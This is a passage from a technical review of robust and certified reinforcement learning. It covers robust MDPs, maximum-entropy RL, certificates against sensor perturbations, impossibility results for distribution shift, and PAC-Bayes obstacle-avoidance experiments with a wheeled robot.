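No formula based only on γ and ε can improve on the coupling bound, because a simple example attains it exactly. A robot that earns 1 per step might never crash in the nominal model but crash with probability ε per step in the altered one. Its return then falls from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ + γε), and the difference equals the bound. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, and with a crash probability of 0.01 the first crash comes after about 100 steps on average, so the robot loses about half its return.

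Real changes can easily exceed ε = 0.01. If a robot's next position has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a systematic drift of a quarter of a millimetre per step gives a total variation of 0.01. In a simulator with no noise, any drift gives a total variation of 1, because the original and drifted versions never produce the same next state. The bound is vacuous in that case, even if the drift is harmless. The smoothness bound by Wang and colleagues handles such drifts better when the dynamics and policy respond gradually, but not when small differences between states grow quickly.

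### Learning a robust policy from data

In practice, the user has to estimate the nominal model from a finite sample. Chen and colleagues review how much data is needed to find a policy whose robust value is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible, when the user can restart a simulator in any state and try any action. They estimate the nominal probabilities from observed frequencies and apply robust value iteration to the estimate.

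For an ordinary MDP, the number of samples per state–action pair grows as 1/[(1 − γ)³ × tolerance²]. With a total variation radius of σ, one factor of 1 − γ becomes the larger of 1 − γ and σ. A chi-squared radius of σ multiplies the ordinary requirement by a factor that grows with σ. The next table shows these sample requirements for γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1, out of a maximum return of 100. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

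| Uncertainty set | Samples per state–action pair |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | 1 million |
| Total variation, radius 0.01 | 1 million |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | between 11 million and 33 million |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | about 100 million |

The fourth row gives a range because there is still a gap between what the algorithm needs and what anyone has proved necessary. The two match in the other rows.

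Learning a robust policy can take less data than learning an ordinary one. Chen and colleagues explain that a large total variation radius compresses the range of robust values. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step, so the robust values of any two states differ by at most 9.2 instead of 100. Errors in the estimated probabilities then matter less. This is of little benefit to the user, because learning is easier only when the guarantee covers changes so damaging that good and bad states have similar robust values.

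Chi-squared sets have the opposite effect because they magnify rare events. If the nominal crash probability is 1 in 10,000, a chi-squared radius of 1 lets the adversary raise it to about 1 in 100. The learner therefore has to estimate very small probabilities accurately, which takes a lot of data. But if the nominal crash probability is exactly zero, no chi-squared radius allows a crash.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which the policy learns only from its own runs in the nominal environment. The algorithm's average shortfall per run, compared with the best robust policy, goes to zero as the number of runs grows. The bound on the total shortfall depends on a measure of how complicated the robust value functions are. It doesn't grow with the number of states or actions, which makes it relevant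 to large problems.

This result also assumes that the altered dynamics allow only transitions that are possible in the nominal environment, which is a condition on the support of the dynamics. KL and chi-squared sets satisfy this condition automatically, but total variation sets need it as an extra assumption. Ghosh and colleagues note that without it, the amount of data required can be exponentially large. This is because the adversary could push the policy into states that it never visited during training.

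None of these results helps to justify the radius, which is an input to the algorithm. More data can shrink only the part of the radius that covers estimation error. For estimation error, Grand-Clément shows that if the user builds the uncertainty set from data so that it contains the true training dynamics with 95% probability, then the robust return is a valid lower bound on the return under those dynamics with at least 95% probability. To cover a later change as well, the user must enlarge the set by an assumed amount.

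### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Some training methods may produce robust policies without a chosen radius. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step:

objective = expected sum of [reward + α × entropy of the action distribution].

Entropy measures how unpredictable the action is. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and 1.39 nats for one that chooses evenly among four actions. The coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. Soft Actor-Critic, which PB-SAC extends, belongs to this family.

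Practitioners had long suspected that such policies tolerate surprises better, since a policy that knows several routes to a goal can still succeed when one is blocked. Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version of this claim. Their theorem requires training on a more pessimistic reward,

(1/T) × ln(reward) + entropy of the next state,

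where T is the length of the run and the original rewards are positive. If the policy reaches a maximum-entropy objective of J on this pessimistic reward, then its objective on the original reward is at least T × e^J for every choice of dynamics in a certain set.

The objective and the policy determine the set of altered dynamics. For each altered version, the ratio of the old to the new transition probabilities is summed over all actions and next states, and the logarithm of that sum is added up over the states the policy visits. The average of this total must be at most T times the policy's average entropy plus the average entropy of the next state. A more random policy therefore has a higher limit. Within the limit, the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

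By these definitions, the set usually doesn't even contain the training dynamics, so it is hard to see what a user could certify with it. If the dynamics don't change, every ratio is 1, and each step requires a budget equal to the logarithm of the number of actions times the number of states. With 4 actions and 100 states, that is ln 400, or 5.99 nats per step. The budget is that large only if the actions and the next states are both completely random.

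Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that they don't know how their set relates to the more usual KL sets, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those. They note that the pessimistic reward requires knowledge of the dynamics, except in special cases where the next state is equally unpredictable everywhere.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. In a simulated peg-insertion task, a search algorithm was used to search for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy kept working, and for larger shifts both failed. In a puck-pushing task, Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck partway through the run, and only the policy with the largest α could handle the larger displacements. In tests with altered body masses,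 maximum-entropy training with a large α did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

These results support using a large entropy bonus when a policy may face unfamiliar dynamics, but they don't provide a radius. The 2 cm figure came from testing this policy on this task, and a user couldn't have calculated it from α beforehand.

### Altered observations

Sensor errors need a different model because they change the policy's observations without changing the environment. In a state-adversarial MDP, an adversary replaces the true state s with a false observation from a permitted set B(s), such as all readings within 5 cm of the correct ones. The policy chooses its action based on the false observation, but the next state depends on the true state and that action. The size of B(s) is the shift limit.

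In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) compute certificates for this model with a system called Carol. Abstract interpretation, a method from software verification, tracks a whole set of possible values instead of a single value. In the simplest version, the set is an interval for each variable. The result of every operation on the intervals must include all outcomes that could occur, though it may also include some that couldn't.

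One of their examples has a single number as its state, starting at 1. The policy's action equals the observed state, the next state is the true state plus the action plus random noise that averages zero, and the reward is the true state plus the action. Without an adversary, the expected rewards over two steps are 2 and 4, for a return of 6. Suppose each observation can be wrong by up to 0.5. Ignoring the noise, which doesn't affect the average here, the calculation goes as follows:

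1. The true state is 1, so the observation and the action both lie between 0.5 and 1.5.
2. The next true state lies between 1.5 and 2.5.
3. The second observation can be off by another 0.5, so it lies between 1 and 3, and so does the second action.
4. Adding the two states and two actions gives a return between 4 and 8.

The certificate is the lower end, 4. It covers every adversary within the limit, including one that plans its two errors together. The chain of intervals is a proof, which another program can check.

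The interval bound is exact in this example, but interval bounds can be very loose because interval arithmetic doesn't track relationships between variables. Suppose the state lies between −1 and 1, and the policy subtracts the state it observes from the true state. With correct observations, the next state is always zero. But interval arithmetic treats the true and observed states as unrelated values between −1 and 1, so it bounds their difference between −2 and 2. The width doubles at every step, so after ten steps the interval runs from −1,024 to 1,024.

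Carol counters this by including the certificate in training. In each round, the learner computes a lower bound on the worst-case reward and adjusts the policy to raise it, which favours policies that are easy to certify. Yang and colleagues tested the system on the same four MuJoCo tasks as PB-SAC. They report much higher certified bounds than two other robust training methods, and similar performance under actual attacks.

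Interval calculations require explicit equations for the dynamics, so Carol learns a model of the environment and widens each interval by the model's estimated error. Because this error is an estimate, the certificate holds only with high probability. It also assumes that the environment's randomness is added noise that doesn't depend on the state or action. Since the model describes the training environment, the certificate doesn't cover a robot whose sensors are slightly wrong if the floor has also become slippery.

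### Policy smoothing

Policy smoothing gives a certificate for altered observations without a model of the dynamics or an analysis of the neural network. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every sensor reading before passing it to the policy, both in testing and in use. The noise makes observations with and without an adversary hard to tell apart, so the probability of success can't change much.

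Let p be the probability of a successful run with noise but no adversary, and let d be the total perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all readings in the run. The probability of success under attack is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, p = 0.9 corresponds to z = 1.28. A total perturbation equal to s reduces this to 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is 0.61.

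For a single fixed perturbation, the formula is a standard fact about shifted Gaussian distributions. The proof is more complicated for a run, because the adversary can adapt its later perturbations to what it observes, but the same formula holds. An adaptive adversary can do no more damage than one that uses its whole budget at the first step, aiming for the most harmful outcome possible.

| Total perturbation d | Guaranteed success if p = 0.9 | Guaranteed success if p = 0.99 |
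|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 s | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 1 s | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 2 s | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 3 s | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The value of p has to come from tests. With a held-out bound, about 930 successes in 1,000 noisy runs are enough to certify a p of 0.9 at 99% confidence. The certificate therefore covers altered observations only if D is unchanged.

The budget also covers the whole run, so it allows only a small error in each reading. The wheeled robot takes 20 distance readings at each of 100 steps, or 2,000 per run. Suppose the user adds noise of 10 cm to each reading. A total perturbation of 10 cm, spread evenly, allows an error of only 10/√2000 cm per reading, or 2.2 mm. A constant bias of that size in the depth sensor would use up the budget and lower the guarantee from 0.9 to 0.61, although it would be tiny compared with the noise that the policy already tolerates. Adding more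 noise increases the budget in proportion, but a robot with noisier readings will crash more often even without a perturbation.

### Changes outside the sets

Many ordinary changes are too large for these observation certificates. If one of the robot's depth readings sticks at zero for ten steps when the true distance is 5 metres, the total perturbation is about 16 metres, or 158 times the noise in the example. Dusk darkens almost every pixel in a camera image. Knocking the camera a few degrees to one side shifts the whole picture, so most pixels change even though the scene is the same. A person would have little trouble with either image, but both changes are enormous when measured pixel by pixel.

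Other changes affect the environment itself, not just what the robot observes. If someone puts a glass table in the room, the robot's sensor may miss it, and the state-adversarial model could describe that failure as a false reading. But if the training rooms had no tables, the true state is also new, and neither Carol's learned model nor the tests for smoothing included it.

Robust MDPs can in principle cover larger changes, since the user can enlarge the uncertainty set. But a change such as a wet floor affects every step, and over 100 steps, a total variation of 0.05 per step already allows a loss of 83% of the maximum return. KL and chi-squared sets exclude any outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model, such as a wheel falling off. A robust MDP also has a fixed list of states and actions, so it can't represent an object or fault missing from that list, however large the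 radius.

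## Why a limit on the shift must be assumed

Every guarantee that allows for a changed environment takes the size of the change as an input. No theorem can remove this requirement, because two environments can produce identical training data and still differ in which actions are safe.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose every training room has one door. Some test rooms have two doors that look the same, one leading to a corridor and the other to a staircase. The robot has to pick a door, and it falls if it picks the one to the staircase. The staircase is always on the left in world A and always on the right in world B.

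The training rooms are the same in both worlds, so any learning algorithm produces the same policies with the same probabilities in both. Let q be the probability that the robot picks the left door, averaged over training sets and any randomness in the policy. The robot's expected cost in a two-door room is q in world A and 1 − q in world B. These add up to 1, so the expected cost is at least 1/2 in at least one world.

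The argument extends to k doors and k worlds, where only door i is safe in world i. If the robot picks door i with probability qᵢ, its cost in world i is 1 − qᵢ. The k costs add up to k − 1, so their average is 1 − 1/k, and at least one is that high. Picking a door uniformly at random gives exactly this cost in every world, so no policy has a better worst case. With 20 doors, the lowest possible worst-case cost is 0.95.

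A certificate computed from the training data is also the same in every world. The user doesn't know which world is real, so the certificate has to be valid in all of them, and any value below 1 − 1/k is false in at least one.

The confidence level allows some certificates to be false, but this hardly helps. With 20 doors, a certificate of 0.5 or lower can be true in at most two worlds, because the robot can pick at most two doors with a probability of 1/2 or more each, so the certificate is false in at least 18. At 99% confidence, the learner can therefore issue such a certificate for at most 20 × 0.01/18, or about 1.1%, of training sets.

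The proof assumes that the robot gets no clue and that its first mistake is final. A warning sign on one door would help if the robot had learned in training what the sign means. A robot that could back away from the stairs might adapt within the run. If stopping is always safe, a robot can avoid the problem by stopping whenever it sees something unfamiliar. But each exception depends on knowing something about the test environment. For example, stopping is safe in most offices but not on a motorway.

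The proof shows only that training data alone can't guarantee that a trained policy will work in an unfamiliar room. The policy may well work there, since no adversary chooses the real environment.

### How the forced cost grows

Now suppose that a fraction e of test rooms have k doors and that the rest come from D. The total variation between D and D′ is then e. In the worst of the k worlds,

C(D′) ≥ (1 − e) × C(D) + e × (1 − 1/k).

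The total-variation rule gives an upper bound of C(D) + e. The next table compares the two for a robot whose true cost under D is 0.07.

| Share of unseen rooms, e | Forced cost, 2 doors | Forced cost, 20 doors | Total-variation upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.158 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 (vacuous) |

With 20 doors, the forced cost is close to the upper bound throughout. Part of the gap exists because the new rooms replace ordinary ones, and the robot would have crashed in 7% of those anyway. If they replace only rooms where the robot is safe, the forced cost is C(D) + e × (1 − 1/k), and the gap shrinks to e/k. At e = 0.1, the forced cost is then 0.165 and the upper bound is 0.17. A limit on total variation alone therefore can't support a much better bound than the one the simple rule gives.

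Without a limit on e, the user has to allow for e = 1. The user can't get this limit from the training rooms, because none of them has more than one door. Assuming a maximum value for e means assuming a limit B on the shift, measured in total variation.

The argument also holds if the unseen rooms are possible but rare under D. Suppose one room in 100,000 under D has several doors. A training set of 1,000 rooms then contains no such room 99% of the time, so the training data are still nearly always the same in every world. If these rooms make up a tenth of D′, the density ratio is 10,000, and the multiplicative rule is vacuous for any realistic certificate.

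### Impossibility results for classifiers

Researchers in domain adaptation proved results of this kind for classifiers. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied the setting that Breitholtz and Johansson later audited, where only the training examples have labels. They examined three common assumptions:

- Covariate shift: the correct label for any given input is the same in training and testing.
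- Similar inputs: the two distributions of inputs are close, by a distance that counts only differences the available classifiers can detect.
- A good joint classifier: some classifier in the set under consideration has low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good joint classifier are together enough for learning to succeed under a shift. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. With covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions, for every learner and every sample size there is a labelling for which the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The theorems hold for many sets of classifiers, including thresholds on a number line.

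The proof for similar inputs uses a row of closely spaced points. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points, which are all labelled 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The covariate shift assumption holds in both worlds because no input occurs in both training and testing. The distance between the training and test distributions is also small, because any interval contains nearly equal shares of odd and even points. The learner still can't tell which labelling is correct.

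This is consistent with the total-variation rule for policies, which needs a limit on only one distance, because the total variation between the odd and even points is 1, the largest possible value. In addition, the distance used for classifiers compares only inputs, whereas an environment as defined for policies includes the consequences of each action. Two rooms that look the same but have different safe doors are different environments, so a change from one to the other counts towards total variation. Bounds for classifiers need a separate term for changed labels. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives one that adds the total variation between inputs to the average disagreement between the two labelling rules.

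Ben-David and colleagues also showed that reweighting the training data can make matters worse. In a simplified version of their example, training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0 and the rest have label 1. All test inputs lie above 0.9. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, where the training error is lowest, so it predicts 0 for every test input. Reweighting ignores training inputs below 0.9, which moves the threshold to 1, so it predicts 1 for every test input. If the test labels are all 1, reweighting is always right and ordinary training is always wrong. If they are all 0, the reverse is true. The unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases, so the learner can't know whether to reweight.

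In this simplified version, test labels of 0 violate the covariate shift assumption, because the training inputs above 0.9 have label 1. The proof avoids this by interleaving training and test points in that region, so that no input occurs in both sets.

The positive result is hard to apply because assuming a good joint classifier means assuming something about the missing test labels. Breitholtz and Johansson found the same problem in most of the bounds they surveyed.

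### Hardness results for policies

Some negative results for reinforcement learning show what a policy can still lack when the shift is zero or small. Because these results hold even when test environments come from the training distribution, they don't prove that a limit on the shift is necessary.

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a construction much like the one with k doors, except that the test environment is drawn at random from the k possibilities and the learner may know their distribution exactly. If the k environments are equally likely, any policy still earns 1 − 1/k less on average than one chosen with knowledge of which environment was drawn.

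This rules out a policy that is close to the best one for each separate environment. A certificate can still be valid, because a PAC-Bayes bound would correctly give a high expected cost. Ye and colleagues also prove that their algorithm can meet a weaker goal, which is to find a policy whose average return over D is within ε of the best. The number of training environments it needs grows as 1/ε², as in supervised learning. So pre-training without access to the target can give good average performance, but only over the distribution that supplied the training environments.

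Similarity between environments doesn't guarantee that a learner can find a good policy either. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, consider environments with the same states and actions. Their rewards differ by at most ξ_r per step and their transitions by a total variation of at most ξ_t. If a run has H steps and its total reward is at most 1, any policy's expected return differs between two such environments by at most

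H × (ξ_r + ξ_t).

For a run of 100 steps, a total difference of 0.001 per step can change the return by at most 0.1, so a policy that solves one environment nearly solves them all. At 0.01 per step, the bound is 1, which is vacuous.

Malik and colleagues proved that learning can become intractable at about this point, when the difference per step is comparable to 1/H. Their theorem gives the learner several advantages:

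- The transitions are deterministic and identical in every environment, so only the rewards vary.
- Some policy is optimal in all the environments from the common starting state.
- A known, efficient algorithm can solve any single environment.
- The learner can draw environments for free and try any action in any state.

Even so, finding a policy within 1/4 of the best linear policy can require a number of trials proportional to the smaller of |A|ᴴ and 2ᵈ, where |A| is the number of actions, H is the number of steps and d is the number of features describing each state and action. With four actions, 20 steps and at least 40 features, this is about a trillion, before a constant factor. The proof uses a tree of decisions in which only one path works in every environment. Small differences in reward are enough to hide that path, so the learner has to search through the paths to find it.

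The problem becomes tractable under the stronger condition that one policy is nearly optimal from *every* state in every environment and that all environments share the same deterministic transitions. An algorithm can then find a good policy by fixing one action at a time. For each step, it tries every action in a sample of environments and keeps the action with the best estimated future return. The number of trials it needs grows only polynomially, no matter how much the rewards differ. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is far from practice, but the result shows that sharing a good policy can matter more than having similar rewards.

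### Data without environment labels

Training data can also fail to show differences between the environments it came from. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied runs recorded in several environments, without labels showing which environment each run came from.

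They proved that a learner can't distinguish such a dataset from recordings made in one average environment. For each action, this average gives more weight to the environments whose recordings contain that action more often. A standard offline method that outputs a policy without memory therefore learns the best policy for this average environment, which may not exist.

The example has two environments, each with one state and the same three actions. The recorded runs come from people or programs that almost always acted well. In these runs, the top action appears only in the environment where it earns 1, and the bottom action only in the other, where it also earns 1. The middle action appears only where it earns 0. From the merged data, the learner estimates that the top and bottom actions always earn 1 and the middle one always earns 0. Averaged over the two environments, the learned policy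 earns 0, while always taking the middle action would earn 0.5.

Wang, Yang and colleagues proved that two modified algorithms can come close to the policy with the best average performance when the environments are labelled. The bound on the shortfall has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of environments. The other depends on how well the recordings cover the states and actions that the best policy would use, so more runs without those actions won't help. The result also assumes that training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution.

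### What can replace a numerical limit

A user can avoid choosing a number for B by adding information that rules out some of the possible worlds. There are several ways to do this, and each uses data from the test environments or an assumption about them.

Sampling from the test source is the simplest approach. If a company draws its 500 training rooms at random from the buildings where the robot will work, and 1% of those rooms have two doors, the sample has a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. If a particular kind of room appears in none of 1,000 draws, we can be 99% confident that it makes up at most 0.46% of the source. This limit on e comes from data, but it is valid only if future rooms come from the same source, so the user is assuming that B is zero instead of setting a numerical limit.

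Overlapping support with a bounded density ratio, by contrast, allows D′ to differ from D. If no environment is more than ten times as common in testing as in training, two-door rooms that make up 10% of D′ must make up at least 1% of D. A sample of 1,000 training rooms will then almost certainly include some, since the chance of including none is at most about 1 in 23,000, although the learner may need more examples to solve the problem. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, write that adaptation is impossible without assumptions but that strict conditions such as covariate shift make principled methods possible. The odd-and-even example shows why covariate shift needs overlap as well. The maximum ratio is still a numerical limit on the shift, expressed in different units, and training data can't reveal it.

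*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a bound that measures how much two distributions fail to overlap, instead of requiring complete overlap. Measuring this requires data from the test distribution.

### Shared causes and invariant policies

Causal structure can sometimes justify a guarantee for environments that never occurred in training. If the colour of a key has no effect on whether it opens a door, a robot trained with red and green keys should be able to use a grey one, even though the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation is 1.

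Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) designed a training method around this idea in *Invariant Policy Optimization*. Two of the three also worked on *PAC-Bayes Control*, and they present the new method partly as a response to a weakness of PAC-Bayes bounds, which require the user to limit the shift in advance. They divide the training environments into groups called domains, such as rooms with red keys and rooms with green keys. They then look for a representation of the observations for which a single policy is optimal in every domain. A policy that relies on redness would not be optimal in the rooms with green keys.

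Invariant policy optimisation (IPO) searches for an invariant policy by treating training as a game. Each domain has its own policy, and the robot acts on the average of these policies. The algorithm updates the domains' policies in turn, changing each one to increase the average policy's reward in that domain's rooms while keeping the others fixed. Under mild technical conditions, the points where no such update can increase the reward correspond to invariant policies. The algorithm may not reach one, because such points are difficult to find in general.

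Sonar and colleagues compared IPO with ordinary training in three simulated tasks. One was a control problem with 20 state variables, where the policy also received 1,000 distracting readings that changed from domain to domain. With ten training domains, the cost in a new domain was 43.2 for IPO, 68.8 for ordinary training, and 32.1 for a policy that observed the true state. In a small gridworld, both methods earned 0.94 with the red and green keys used in training. With grey keys, IPO earned 0.85 and ordinary training 0.80.

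In the third task, a robot arm learned to open doors with a hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, then faced much stiffer ones. At a friction of 1.1, it succeeded 99.0% of the time with IPO and 96.6% with ordinary training. At 1.5, the rates were 81.0% and 78.2%, but this difference is weak evidence for IPO because each method had only five training runs, with a standard deviation between runs of about 13 percentage points. The difference in technique was clearer. With IPO, the arm learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs. With ordinary training, it did so in one run, mixed two techniques in another, and pushed with the outside of the hook in the other three.

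These results support the method but don't provide a certificate, and Sonar and colleagues leave rigorous guarantees to future work. They also state that generalising to new domains may be impossible without further assumptions about how these new domains relate to the training ones. For example, training in rooms with red and green keys can't rule out a world where grey keys set off an alarm, so the user has to assume that colour stays irrelevant.

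Even correct causal assumptions may not be enough. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows that, in many linear classification problems, the invariant features must also overlap between training and testing. For the robot, the keys' colours could then be new, but their positions and shapes could not be too unfamiliar. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that low training error and features with similar distributions in training and testing are not enough either, because the relationship between features and labels can change.

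### Data from the target

Runs in the test environment can show which world the robot is in. With 20 doors, a robot that tries them in random order falls 9.5 times on average before finding the safe one, which identifies the world. This works if the world stays fixed and the user can tolerate the falls.

Ye and colleagues studied how much earlier training can reduce such losses. Their method prepares a list of policies that together work well in nearly all environments from D, then tries them in the test environment and discards those that earn less reward than expected. If a few environments account for most of D, the list is short and training can reduce the loss a lot. But in some problems the advantage nearly disappears over many episodes. Even a learner that knows D exactly still has at least about a sixteenth of the total loss of a learner that knows nothing about D, because both eventually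 learn most of what they need from the test environment.

Unlabelled test data can also help under other assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of the data can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often easy to collect. For a robot, the equivalent might be photographs of the rooms where it will work, which would show that some rooms have two doors but not which door leads to the stairs.

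A user who has a few labelled examples from the target can combine them with the training data. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010) derives the best weighting of the two from the distance between the distributions, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the classifiers. Its bound is always at least as tight as one that uses target data alone. The calculation still depends on the distance, but the user now has data to estimate part of it.

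### Training on very varied environments

Engineers often randomise friction, masses, lighting and layouts in simulation, hoping that the range will include real conditions. One objection is that a policy trained on enough variety won't meet anything truly new, so a separate limit on the shift seems unnecessary.

There is evidence that training on a wider variety of domains helps. In the control problem with distracting readings, ordinary training on two domains gave a cost of 97.7 in new domains, while training on ten gave 68.8. The extra domains made it harder for the policy to rely on readings that happened to be useful in only one of them. But 68.8 was still more than twice the cost achieved with direct access to the state.

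Training on varied environments replaces the assumption that "the shift is at most B" with the assumption that "the training distribution covers the test environments". The amount of weight D gives to the test environments still matters, because a certificate on D bounds the average cost over all of D. If training covers ten kinds of building equally and the robot will work in only one, the density ratio is 10, so a certificate of 0.07 guarantees only that the test cost is at most 0.7. With 100 kinds of building, the same certificate guarantees nothing.

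The density ratio grows quickly with the number of randomised parameters. If ten independent parameters vary uniformly in training, each over a range twice as wide as in deployment, the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. To guarantee a test cost of 0.2, the user would need a certificate of about 0.0002 on D. At 99% confidence, this takes about 23,600 held-out environments without a crash. A simulator could supply that many, but the user needs to know the deployment ranges to calculate the ratio, and could then get a better guarantee by testing inside those ranges.

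Variety can also make the task harder. The example by Ye and colleagues shows that if rooms that look the same require different actions, training on all of them doesn't help a policy that gets only one attempt. They conclude that when large losses are unacceptable, finding a training environment close to the target matters more than training on diverse ones. This advice is sound if environments require opposite actions. It is less convincing when one policy works nearly everywhere, as with the coloured keys, because extra environments can help the learner find that policy.

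The objection is strongest for known physical quantities. An engineer can measure the friction of many floors, and may then be able to defend the claim that training covers the range more easily than a limit of 0.09 nats. But a generator varies only what its designers thought to include. If it never produces a room with two identical doors, widening the ranges of friction and lighting won't produce one, and the user still has to assume how often such rooms will occur.

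## Simulated tests of the bounds

In a simulator, researchers can compare a certificate with the true cost almost exactly. Running a policy in 100,000 new rooms estimates its crash rate to within about 0.002. The researchers also write the program that generates the rooms, so they know the training rooms are independent draws and can calculate the distance between D and D′. With real environments, both the true cost and the size of the shift are usually unknown.

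These tests measure how far the certificates lie above the true cost, which the proofs don't establish. They add little evidence that the theorems are true, since those are already proved. A few valid certificates can't confirm the 99% confidence level, because that would take hundreds of new training sets with a certificate computed from each.

Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on several control tasks, but each certificate covered only new runs in the environment where its data were collected. The experiments on PAC-Bayes control, which began with a conference paper in 2018, change the environment.

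### Obstacle avoidance

Majumdar and colleagues scattered cylinders with radii of 5 to 20 cm at random around the room and always started the wheeled robot from the same spot. The 50 steering rules differed in how strongly the robot reacted to obstacles in each direction. The certificates hold with 99% confidence, and they estimated each true cost from 100,000 new rooms.

| Training rooms | Certificate | True cost | Gap |
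|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 | 0.013 |

The true cost hardly changes from row to row. A hundred rooms were enough to find good steering rules, and the other 9,900 only tightened the certificate.

Some of the margin was necessary because training costs can understate the true cost. Maurer's formula implies that the robot's training cost with 100 rooms was below 0.05, although its true cost was 0.087.

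In a second version of the experiment, the robot had ten adjustable steering weights instead of a list of 50 rules. With 100 training rooms, the certificate was 0.224 and the true cost was 0.075. This robot crashed less often than the one with 50 rules but had a higher certificate, so choosing the robot with the lower certificate would have meant choosing the less safe one.

A user could test the robot directly in 100,000 generated rooms, so the experiment is mainly useful for estimating how loose the bound might be when few environments are available.

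### A known shift in obstacle size

To test the robust bound, Majumdar and colleagues changed only the distribution of obstacle sizes. Each room had a single obstacle radius. Small radii were more common in training, while every radius was equally likely in testing, so the average radius was 11 cm larger in testing. The shift limit B was set to 0.0819 nats, the actual distance between the two distributions, so it included no safety margin.

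With 5,000 training rooms, the robust certificate was 0.197 and the true cost on D′ was 0.082. With unlimited training data, the user would know the cost under D, which was about 0.055, and the KL limit would then give a bound of 0.168. The finite sample therefore accounts for about 0.029 of the gap between the certificate and the true cost. The remaining 0.086 comes from the shift limit, which also covers distributions more harmful than the actual D′.

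| Training rooms | Robust certificate | True cost on D′ | Looseness from sample size | Looseness from shift limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| 5,000 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.017 | 0.088 |

More data removes most of the first kind of looseness but none of the second, so at 10,000 rooms the shift limit accounts for more than 80% of the gap. The larger obstacles raised the true cost by about half (from 0.054 to 0.082 in the experiment with 5,000 rooms), whereas the worst distribution within the same KL limit would have tripled it.

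A user who ignores the shift can get a false guarantee. In the experiment, the ordinary certificate for D was 0.107 with 500 rooms and 0.070 with 5,000. The true cost on D′ was 0.082, so the first certificate would have held there only by luck, and the second, tightened by more data from the wrong distribution, would have been false.

Majumdar and colleagues also trained robots directly on rooms from D′, the test source. With only 500 of these rooms, the ordinary certificate was 0.170, lower than the robust certificate from 10,000 rooms drawn from D. The rooms from D′ therefore improved the guarantee, but the robots themselves were no better than those trained on D, with true costs between 0.079 and 0.083.

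A real user wouldn't know B to three significant figures. Doubling it as a precaution would raise the certificate for 5,000 rooms from about 0.2 to about 0.25. Other distances wouldn't necessarily help. The total variation between these two distributions is about 0.15, so the total-variation rule gives 0.22. The Wasserstein distance between the radii is 11 cm. If the crash rate rose by at most 0.005 per centimetre, the Wasserstein rule would give 0.125, but the user would first have to establish that limit.

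These results date from 2020, and later work has extended the approach. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) applies bounds for a given policy to repeated simulated runs, with a correction for choosing among several candidates. Robust versions of the bounds tolerate a specified amount of shift between simulation and reality. The paper confirmed that the bounds were valid in several MuJoCo tasks, including one in which a robot manipulates an object. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) removes the requirement that costs have a known maximum. It also allows the distribution of disturbances to change between training and use, without requiring the user to identify the new distribution. According to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), roboticists still use PAC-Bayes bounds, both as certificates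 and as training objectives.

### Grasping unfamiliar objects

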